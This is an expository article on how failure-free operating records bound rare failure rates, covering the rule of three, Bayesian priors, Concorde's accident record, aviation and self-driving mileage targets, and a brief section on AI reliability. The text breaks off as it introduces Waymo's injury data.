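# Operating records as statistical evidence that rare failures are rare

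## Failures, exposure and rates

An operating record is a history of how much a system has run and what went wrong while it ran. Engineers, regulators and companies offer such records as evidence of safety, as does anyone who concludes that a lift or a piece of software is safe because it has run for years without incident. This reasoning can be good or nearly worthless, depending on how much the system has run compared with how rare the failure needs to be.

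Suppose a controller in a chemical plant has run for ten years without a dangerous failure. If controllers of this design failed about once a year, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 22,000, so the owner can reject that rate. If they failed about once in ten years, 37% of owners would still see no failure in ten years, and if they failed once in a thousand years, 99% would. The record is strong evidence against yearly failures, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one failure per thousand years from one per million years. If a thousand such controllers each ran for ten years without a failure, the combined record would cover 10,000 controller-years, and a rate of one failure per thousand years would be as implausible as yearly failure was for the single controller.

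### The basic terms

A *failure* is the specified harmful event whose frequency is in question, such as a fatal crash or a reactor that does not shut down. Standards often use the word more broadly. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the definition from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, and that definition includes operation "in any way other than as required". The narrow sense is more useful for reading a record, but whoever cites the record has to name the event first, because a car fleet with no fatal crashes may still have had many minor collisions.

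*Exposure* is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. The *exposure unit* is whatever counts as one trial, such as a mile, an hour, a demand or a conversation. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and a *clean record* is a stretch of exposure in which nobody observed a failure.

Multiplying a failure rate by the exposure gives the expected number of failures, which is often the easiest way to understand a tiny rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) does this for critical aircraft electronics, where the usual requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit exactly would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

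A rate also belongs to a way of using the system. The *operating profile* is the set of situations a system meets in use, together with how often it meets each. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the dependence as a sum. For a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way,

probability of failure on a demand = Σ P(x) · F(x),

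where x runs over all possible demands, P(x) is the share of use that demand x makes up, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The program fixes the F values and the user fixes the P values. Two people running identical software can therefore have very different failure rates.

Zhao gives an example from language models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Treat those scores as shares of right answers, and a user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten would meet errors about 13% of the time. Reverse the mix and the figure is about 41%. (These mixes are invented, but nobody has to touch the model to get from one figure to the other.)

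For the same reason, hours of testing do not automatically count as exposure. Testers hunting for bugs deliberately pick awkward cases. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, reserve the term "statistical testing" for tests that a random process generates with the same probabilities as actual use. Results from such tests directly give an estimate of the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate from a bug hunt, an analyst must first correct for the biased choice of cases.

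### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Some safety systems act only when needed, so their reliability requirement is a probability of failure on demand. The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has to shut the reactor down when something else goes wrong. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that its requirement was 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands. Flight-control software works throughout a flight, so its requirement is a rate per hour. IEC 61508 has a separate table for each case. SIL 4, the strictest of its four safety integrity levels, means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per demand for systems that act occasionally, and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for systems that act continuously or very often.

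Converting between a failure probability per demand and a failure rate per year requires knowing how often demands come. A shutdown system that fails on one demand in a thousand will fail about once in a thousand years if it gets one demand a year, and about once in three years if it gets one a day. Waiting time doesn't count as exposure in a per-demand record, so a protection system that has stood ready for thirty years and responded to four demands has an exposure of four demands.

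Even for continuous systems, the hour can be the wrong unit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely during take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. A long-haul fleet accumulates many flight hours for each landing.

The IEC 61508 term "average probability of dangerous failure on demand" is misleading because it measures unavailability, roughly the share of time in which the safety function cannot act. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software that is always ready but sometimes answers wrongly has zero unavailability and still fails some of its demands. The standard's per-hour measure has no such mismatch, since it equals the failure rate when failures arrive at a constant rate.

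### Two simple models

The calculations behind most claims from operating records use one of two models. The first, for demands, is the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two outcomes and a constant chance of failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains it with an urn of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. White is a success and black is a failure. If a fraction p of the balls are black, the chance of n white balls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one black ball in a thousand, a run of 1,000 white draws has a chance of 37%, and a run of 3,000 a chance of 5%. (The rule of three, by which n clean trials put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n, comes from this formula.)

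Putting the ball back and stirring make the arithmetic valid. Without them, the mix in the urn would change from draw to draw. For software, Ladkin's equivalent is to start every run from the same initial state, with nothing left in memory from the run before. Reactor protection fits the model well. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, attribute this to how infrequent demands are. The last demand may have been a year ago, and its outcome can hardly affect the next.

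The Poisson process is the model for continuous operation. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate λ and that the chance of one in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the system has already run. The chance of running for a time t without a failure is e^(−λt), the formula used for the chemical plant figures. When failures are rare, the Poisson and urn models agree almost exactly. At one failure per thousand hours, the chance of a thousand hours without a failure is 37%, the same as for a thousand draws from the urn.

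If the failure rate is constant, only total exposure matters, so one copy of a program running for a million hours provides as much evidence as a million copies running for an hour each. Daniels and Tudor (2022) object in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the million short runs give no confidence that the software will last two hours. They are right when failure becomes more likely the longer a program runs, as when it slowly fills its memory. The rate is then not constant, so the constant-rate model is the wrong one to use.

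### Wear, design faults and the leap day

Mechanical parts corrode, fatigue and vary in manufacture, so nominally identical parts break at different times. Nobody disputes the use of statistics for these failures. A design fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs. IEC 61508 calls the first kind of failure "random" and the second "systematic", and it classes all software failures as systematic. Some engineers conclude that statistics do not apply to software at all. Daniels and Tudor come close to this view when they suggest that the honest answer to a request for a software reliability figure is a 1 or a 0.

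Littlewood replies that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when the failure will happen. A program that has failed once on some input will fail on that input every time until someone repairs it. But nobody knows when the program will next receive that input. This uncertainty alone makes the sequence of failures unpredictable, even when the program is completely deterministic.

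Faults differ enormously in how often they are triggered. In data that Edward Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years lowers it by 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore have an excellent record because it really does fail rarely.

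Daniels and Tudor's best counterexample is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times before a counter overflows on the next run. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a system whose behaviour depends on the date needs a proper sample of dates, and that leaving some out is a textbook mistake. Ladkin (2022) makes the same point in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, where he calls 29 February an input that the record never contained. The counter's value carries over from one run to the next, so those runs were not independent trials.

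This succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to someone with an actual record, who has to know that the date matters before sampling dates. Daniels and Tudor are right that listing everything a program depends on is very difficult, and Ladkin himself warns against using figures from the standard's table without checking that the model fits. The statistics work for triggers that occur irregularly in the kind of use the record covers, but they give no protection against a trigger that was absent from that kind of use.

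### What "95% confident" means

In a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a thousand demands, with 95% confidence", one in a thousand describes the system and 95% describes the assessment. People interpret the 95% in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In the classical theory of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, 95% is a property of a procedure, which gives correct bounds at least 95% of the time when used on many sets of data. Suppose an assessor sees 3,000 demands without a failure and declares the failure probability to be below one in a thousand. The 95% means that if the true probability were one in a thousand or worse, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being better than one in a thousand. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) quote Neyman rejecting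 that reading. They also quote an early critic, Bowley, who wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick" because it did not supply the probability that people wanted.

That probability is a degree of belief given the evidence, and calculating it requires a prior, a statement of what the assessor believed before seeing the record. The prior can matter a great deal. Suppose every system on the market either fails one demand in a thousand or never fails. If the two sorts are equally common, a system that has met 3,000 demands without a failure has about a 5% chance of being the sort that fails. If 99 systems in 100 are the sort that fails, that chance is 83% after the same record, even though the procedure and its 95% are the same in both markets.

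Littlewood and Strigini prefer the degree-of-belief approach, which statisticians call Bayesian, because it gives a probability for the event people care about. They show that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance of surviving a further s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore 50%. The same prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, which matches the classical bound. This agreement helps to explain why so many people switch between the two meanings without noticing. It disappears once the assessor has firm prior beliefs, good or bad.

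### Why AI raises the question

AI systems accumulate exposure quickly. A popular chatbot receives thousands of requests in the time a reactor protection system receives one demand, although a request may not be a fair unit of exposure. The failures people fear most from AI systems are very rare or have never happened, so even an enormous record without one may be too small to support the claimed failure rate.

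The system behind the record also keeps changing, as developers replace their models every few months. Zhao treats the model's weights, standing instructions, filters and document retrieval as parts of the assessed system, and a change to any of them can undermine the earlier evidence. He cites measurements showing that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

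## What a record with no failures shows

In the urn model, a system with failure probability p completes n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor with a failure-free record knows n but not p, and uses this formula to work out which values of p the record makes implausible.

### The rule of three

The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value solves

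(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 2.996, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system handles three million demands without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per demand is about one in a million. For a system that runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/t after a time t without a failure.

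The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At n = 30 it is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%. At n = 20 the figures are 13.9% and 15%, and by n = 1,000 the difference is too small to matter. The rule is always slightly too high. In letters to a statistics journal (Browne and Eddings, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*), Browne suggested improving the rule to 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. Eddings pointed out that the exact bound is also the p at which a clean record is 20 times less probable than it would be for a system that never fails.

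Louis published the approximation in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors two years later in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of their examples. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The bound would fall to the old agent's level only after 2,000 patients without a reaction.

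In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Under the rule, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 per 1,000 operations or 12 per 100, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that calling keyhole surgery "the method of choice" based on one such series was premature or even irresponsible.

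### Other confidence levels, and records with a failure in them

The 3 in the rule comes from the choice of 95% confidence. The multiplier is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, warns in *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* that an ordinary two-sided "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence when there are no events, because all the possible error is on one side. The multiplier for that interval is about 3.7, so two people who both report "95%" for the same clean record can give upper limits on the failure rate that differ by almost a quarter.

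Even a system that meets the required limit may fail during the demonstration. To show a failure probability below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials in a row without a failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) includes the case of a system whose true failure probability is 0.5%, half the limit. Such a system completes all 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

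A record with one failure still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If m is the expected number of failures over the whole record, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), and setting this to 0.05 gives m = 4.74. For at most two failures, the chance is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2), which gives m = 6.30 at the same threshold. Dividing m by the exposure gives the 95% upper bound on the rate.

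| Failures seen | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 3.89 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

A tester who planned on 300 clean trials and saw one failure would therefore need about 475 trials in all, with no second failure, to reach the same bound. The failure has to stay in the count, because a tester who discards the record after each failure and starts again will eventually get 300 clean trials from almost any system.

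### Why the bound is not an estimate

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk", which is an unfortunate label because a system with a higher risk can still produce the record up to 5% of the time. The bound also isn't evidence that the true rate is close to it. It depends only on n, so a flawless system and a mediocre one with equally long clean records get the same bound. As Eypasch and colleagues note, a small series has a higher bound than a large one even when the operation is no more dangerous.

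Treating the bound as an estimate can mislead people who compare systems. Suppose one system has had no failures in 1,000 trials and another has had one. Using the rule of three for the first and the observed frequency for the second gives 0.3% and 0.1%, which makes the system that failed look safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and against combining several bounds. Suppose a service depends on ten components, fails if any of them does, and each component has its own record of 3,000 demands without a failure. Adding the ten bounds gives 1%. But if the ten failure probabilities added up to 1%, the chance of ten clean records would be about e^(−30), which is practically zero. The correct 95% bound on their sum is 0.1%, the same as for one component.

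A system that fails once in n trials on average still has about a 37% chance of completing n trials without a failure, so a record with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is about zero. The record also gives little reason to prefer one rate far below 1 in n to another.

### Concorde

The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents from its first passenger flights in 1976 until a crash near Paris in July 2000. That week, Phillips (2000) wrote in the Washington Post that the crash had changed Concorde from "the safest plane on earth to the most dangerous, statistically speaking".

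Both rankings rested on very few flights. After the crash, the AirSafe Journal gave Concorde a rate of 12.5 fatal events per million flights, which implies about 80,000 flights, since there had been one fatal event. *The Concorde's Uncertain Future* puts the fleet's total below 100,000 flights and gives the most widely used modern jets a rate of about 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights.

On the day before the crash, then, the 95% upper bound on Concorde's rate was 3/80,000, or 37.5 fatal accidents per million flights. That is 25 times the rate of ordinary jets. If Concorde had been exactly as safe as they were, it would have had an 89% chance of reaching 80,000 flights without a fatal accident. If it had been five times as dangerous, the chance would still have been 55%. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than other jets, it needed two million clean flights, which would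 have taken about 600 years at the rate it was flying. (The same division, applied to fatal crashes by human drivers, produces the 275 million miles often quoted for self-driving cars.)

The crash was also weaker evidence than Concorde's fall from first place to last in the ranking suggested. An aircraft with the ordinary rate of 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights has an 11% chance of at least one in 80,000 flights. Counting the crash raises the upper bound on Concorde's rate by a bit more than half, from 37.5 to about 59 per million.

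### Bayesian versions of the bound

Calculating the probability that a system is safe requires a prior, so the rule of three alone does not give it. The simplest prior is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. MIT's *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* dates it to Laplace in 1774 or to Bayes ten years earlier.

With a uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds some value x after n clean trials is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 repeats the earlier calculation with n + 1 in place of n, so the 95% bound is about 3/(n + 1). The prior therefore has the same effect on the bound as one extra clean trial. Jovanovic and Levy published this version in *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), along with a more general form, 3/(n + b), for an assessor whose earlier evidence is equivalent to another b − 1 clean trials.

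Laplace's rule of succession, which comes from the same prior, gives the chance that the next trial fails as 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. After 1,000 clean trials this is about one in a thousand, a third of the 95% bound. With this prior, the assessor can properly speak of the probability that the rate is low, but it is not especially reassuring, because there is still a 37% probability that p is above 1/n.

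Other priors give smaller upper bounds. The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and near 1, and its 95% bound is about 1.9/n. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a prior that puts even more weight there. The resulting "rule of three halves" gives a bound of about 1.5/n. Statisticians describe all of these priors as "uninformative", meaning that they are supposed to let the data determine the conclusion. Yet an assessor with 3,000 demands and no failures can report a bound of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, depending on which prior she picks.

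### The dispute over "uninformative" priors

Winkler and colleagues think this disagreement discredits the idea of an uninformative prior when no events have been observed. In the contrast-agent example, they try a family of priors that runs from the uniform one to priors with nearly all their weight near 0 and 1. Across this family, the 95% bound falls from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. They add that every prior in the family is absurd for this problem because, before any data, each gives a 50% probability that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction.

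Winkler and colleagues would have the assessor use what she already knows. The old agent's risk was 0.15%, so she might expect the new agent's risk to be about the same and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. They fit a curve to those two judgements and update it with the 167 patients who had no failures. The resulting bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives.

Their other complaint is that an upper bound is cautious only when a higher rate would be worse for the decision being made. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know whether she had the disorder, which affects about one newborn in 250,000, or whether this was the test's first false positive. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, and at that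 rate Casey's chance of having the disorder was just under 2%. The authors' own prior gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of about 5%. The supposedly cautious figure therefore made her illness look less likely than it was.

When Browne offered his improved rule, Winkler replied that Browne had printed the exact formula wrongly, with 0.95 where 0.05 belonged. More generally, he attacked "the mindless, uncritical use of simple formulas or rules".

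The main reply to Winkler's side came from Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. As Kerman reports it, they showed by example that priors of the kind Winkler fitted can overwhelm the data even when the sample is much larger than the one the prior is supposed to represent. Kerman then used a similar method to build his own prior from an observed rate of 2 events in 1,400 patients, and supposed that a new trial gave exactly the same result. The updated estimate (the median) was still 16% below the rate seen both times, although the new trial was almost 50 times as large as the sample the prior represented. He also found a second prior that met the same two conditions but represented five times as many patients.

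To have an average of 0.15% and satisfy the other condition, Winkler's curve must put much of its probability very close to zero. It gives about a 49% probability to a risk below one in a billion, before any patient has received the new agent. It is hard to imagine a radiologist believing that about an agent whose predecessor harmed one patient in 700. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) found the same defect in a prior with an average of one in a thousand. Even when the true rate was exactly one in a thousand, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time.

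A record with no failures can't correct such a prior, because a risk of one in a billion would be expected to produce the same record. In Kerman's words, if the rate is not zero "the prior must provide all the evidence to the contrary". Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, studied the same problem for detectors that register no counts. He found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and used Bayesian methods instead, but he too had to choose among several priors.

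Winkler and colleagues are right that nobody's real beliefs look like a uniform prior and that a decision may need more than one cautious number. But their replacement is a poor model for a safety claim, because its bound is low mostly due to a belief that the assessor never stated. The uniform prior has the practical advantage of giving the highest bound among the usual uninformative candidates. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour it partly because it is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. Anyone who uses prior knowledge to claim a bound lower than the uniform prior's should show how much probability their prior places near zero, and why.

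The choice matters even more if the assessor thinks that the system might be perfect. None of the priors so far gives any probability to a p of exactly zero. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1932 what happens when one does, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) goes through the algebra. Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% belief that the system never fails and spreads the rest uniformly. After n clean trials the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2)², where Laplace had 1/(n + 2). With 1,000 clean trials, that opening belief changes the answer from one in a thousand to one in a million. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior consistent with a few defensible beliefs, is one way to limit this freedom.)

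### From a bound to a forecast

People who have to decide whether to keep a system running usually care more about the next stretch of operation than about p itself. For a known p, the chance that the next m trials are all clean is (1 − p)ᵐ. With the uniform prior, an assessor who has seen n clean trials averages this over the values of p that remain plausible, and the result is

chance that the next m trials are clean = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

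For m = 1 this is Laplace's rule. For long records it agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's t/(t + s) for continuous operation, and both give about an even chance of repeating a clean record (m = n). The Jeffreys prior raises that chance to about 71%.

The Concorde fleet was making about 3,300 flights a year. Just before the crash, the uniform prior implied about a 4% chance of a fatal accident in the next year. At the ordinary fatal accident rate for jets, the chance would have been 0.5%.

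If p is at most 3/n, the average number of failures in the next n trials is at most three. The actual number can exceed the average, so Tuyl and colleagues (in the 2009 paper) warn against using the rule of three as a forecast of at most three failures. With the uniform prior and a long record, the chance of no failures in the next n trials is 1/2, of exactly one 1/4, of exactly two 1/8, and so on. The chance of three or fewer is therefore 93.75%, just short of 95%. The chance of four or fewer is 96.9%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for forecasts.

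An even chance of repeating the record is far too weak for a serious hazard. Suppose an operator wants the chance of any failure in the next N trials to be below 1%, and wants this to hold even if the failure probability is as high as the 95% bound allows. When failures are this rare, the chance of at least one in N trials is about N times p. Putting in the bound gives

N · 3/n < 0.01, so n > 300N.

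A record with no failures has to be about 300 times as long as the future period it is used to predict. An airline planning 10,000 flights next year would need a record of three million flights without a failure.

Averaging over p lowers the ratio. With a uniform prior, the chance of a clean run reaches 99% once the record is 99 times as long as the period ahead. With the Jeffreys prior, the record needs to be only about 49 times as long. The ratio of 300 is higher because it is based on a failure rate near the worst that the record allows, while the averages give most of their weight to lower rates. Even at the lowest of these ratios, an operator needs almost 50 years of clean operation to have a 99% chance of a clean year next.

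## How much exposure a safety target requires

Under the rule of three, a safety target requires a failure-free record about as long as three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. The acceptable rates for aircraft system failures and road deaths are so low that the required records are extremely long.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic aircraft failures (roughly, those that would destroy the aircraft) comes from accident history. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance that accompanied the European design code for large aeroplanes, starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. That gives one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if about 100 different failures could each cause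 a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Showing that one of these failures meets its limit takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without that failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. The same fleet could check the limit for all systems together in ten years, since that requires only 30 million hours. An industry can therefore learn from service whether its systems meet their combined limit, though only after years of carrying passengers, but it cannot learn whether a particular failure meets its own limit.

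In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers running one such computer would wait 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 computers running side by side, they would still wait 114 years on average, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

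Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. Testers normally fix each bug they find, and "reliability growth" models use the pace of improvement to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one set of published data, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

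Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a computer receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could complete the required exposure in 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so this approach would save little time.

A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and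 an assessor who took this as proof of independence would understate the failure rate more than 300-fold. The assessor can rule out this error only by measuring joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

In their 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability, Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They also considered experience with earlier products and evidence of good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence fell well short of supporting a figure of 10⁻⁹, and that combining them helped but not enough. In their view, no method then available could validate such a figure for a system that relied on complex software.

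A flight computer may well be as safe as its designers say. The two papers are about whether anyone can demonstrate that before the aircraft enters service. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement until testing could reach it or giving up the claim that experiments support the number, and they found neither "very appealing."

### The RAND study's three questions

Road deaths are much more frequent than 10⁻⁹ per hour, but showing that a car rarely causes them still takes a great deal of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles. Google's self-driving fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3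 million miles in six years, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers would have caused about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

The study first asks how many miles without a failure would show that the failure rate is below a given limit. If F is the limit per mile and C the confidence level, the answer is

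n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

This is the exact form of the rule of three. With F = 1.09 per 100 million miles and C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. It would be 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99%.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so the second question is how far it must drive to estimate its failure rate with a given precision. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. To get that margin down to 20%, the fleet needs

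x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At the human death rate, it takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to reach 96 deaths. This standard is demanding because the estimated rate must be neither much too high nor much too low, whereas a regulator may only want to know that the rate is low enough.

The third question asks how many miles it takes to show that self-driving cars are better than human drivers. Here the test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a fleet that is no better, and 95% confidence limits the chance of that to 5%. It can also fail to recognise a fleet that really is better. The chance that a test detects a real improvement is its *statistical power*. If H is the human rate, and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A, the distance needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is

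n = (1 − A) · H · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (A · H)]².

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a fleet whose death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance the fleet would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, and the test needs that many deaths to distinguish the two rates reliably. Kalra and Paddock note that 5 billion miles would be enough if power were ignored, but then a fleet that really was 20% better would have only an even chance of passing.

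Their results for all three kinds of failure are below. The years in brackets are how long 100 cars would take, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
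| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so every entry in the injury column is about 70 times smaller. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests.

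### Large improvements need far fewer miles

Newspapers mostly summarized this study as "billions of miles". That figure applies to deaths, when the fleet is only slightly better than human drivers or its rate must be estimated precisely. In the formula for the third question, the required distance is proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the fractional improvement over human drivers. A fleet that is 50% better must drive about 1.1 billion miles, one that is 20% better must drive 11 billion, and one that is 5% better must drive 215 billion.

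The difference in expected deaths grows in proportion to the distance, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of the distance. A large difference is therefore detectable while the death counts are still tiny, but a small one takes a very long distance to detect.

The formula also stops working when counts are tiny. It uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) in place of the Poisson distribution, and Kalra and Paddock restrict this approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. Once the improvement exceeds about 31%, the formula gives a mileage too low to expect 30 deaths. For an 80% improvement it gives 177 million miles, which is impossible because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million.

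An exact calculation isn't difficult. Suppose a regulator decides in advance to accept a fleet if it has at most two deaths in 580 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would expect 6.32 deaths over that distance, and its chance of passing is

e^(−6.32) · (1 + 6.32 + 6.32²/2) ≈ 4.9%.

A fleet whose true rate is 80% lower would expect 1.26 deaths, and its chance of passing is

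e^(−1.26) · (1 + 1.26 + 1.26²/2) ≈ 87%.

So 580 million miles are enough for 95% confidence and about 87% power. This is roughly a twentieth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement. The same calculation for other limits on the number of deaths gives the following chances of passing.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Fleet 20% safer | Fleet 50% safer | Fleet 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
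| 0 | 275 million | 9% | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 11% | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 12% | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 711 million | 13% | 46% | 93% |

The top row shows a limitation of the 275 million figure, since a fleet that prevented four deaths in five would still fail the no-deaths test almost half the time. The regulator has to choose a row before the driving starts. If the company can move down a row after each death, a bad fleet gets several chances to pass, and the overall chance of accepting it rises above 5%.

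For injuries, the equivalent of the two-death test takes only about 8 million miles, because it needs the same expected counts and injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles was correct for a 20% improvement, but if the cars were 80% better, a modest taxi fleet could drive enough miles to show the improvement within a year or two.

### Waymo's record on injuries

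Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Waymo publishes its crash data on a page called the Safety Impact hub, and by June 2026 the data covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The hub compares Waymo's crash rate over these miles with a human benchmark, the rate at which people driving in the same areas have crashes of the same kind. The counts below are calculated from the published reductions relative to that benchmark.

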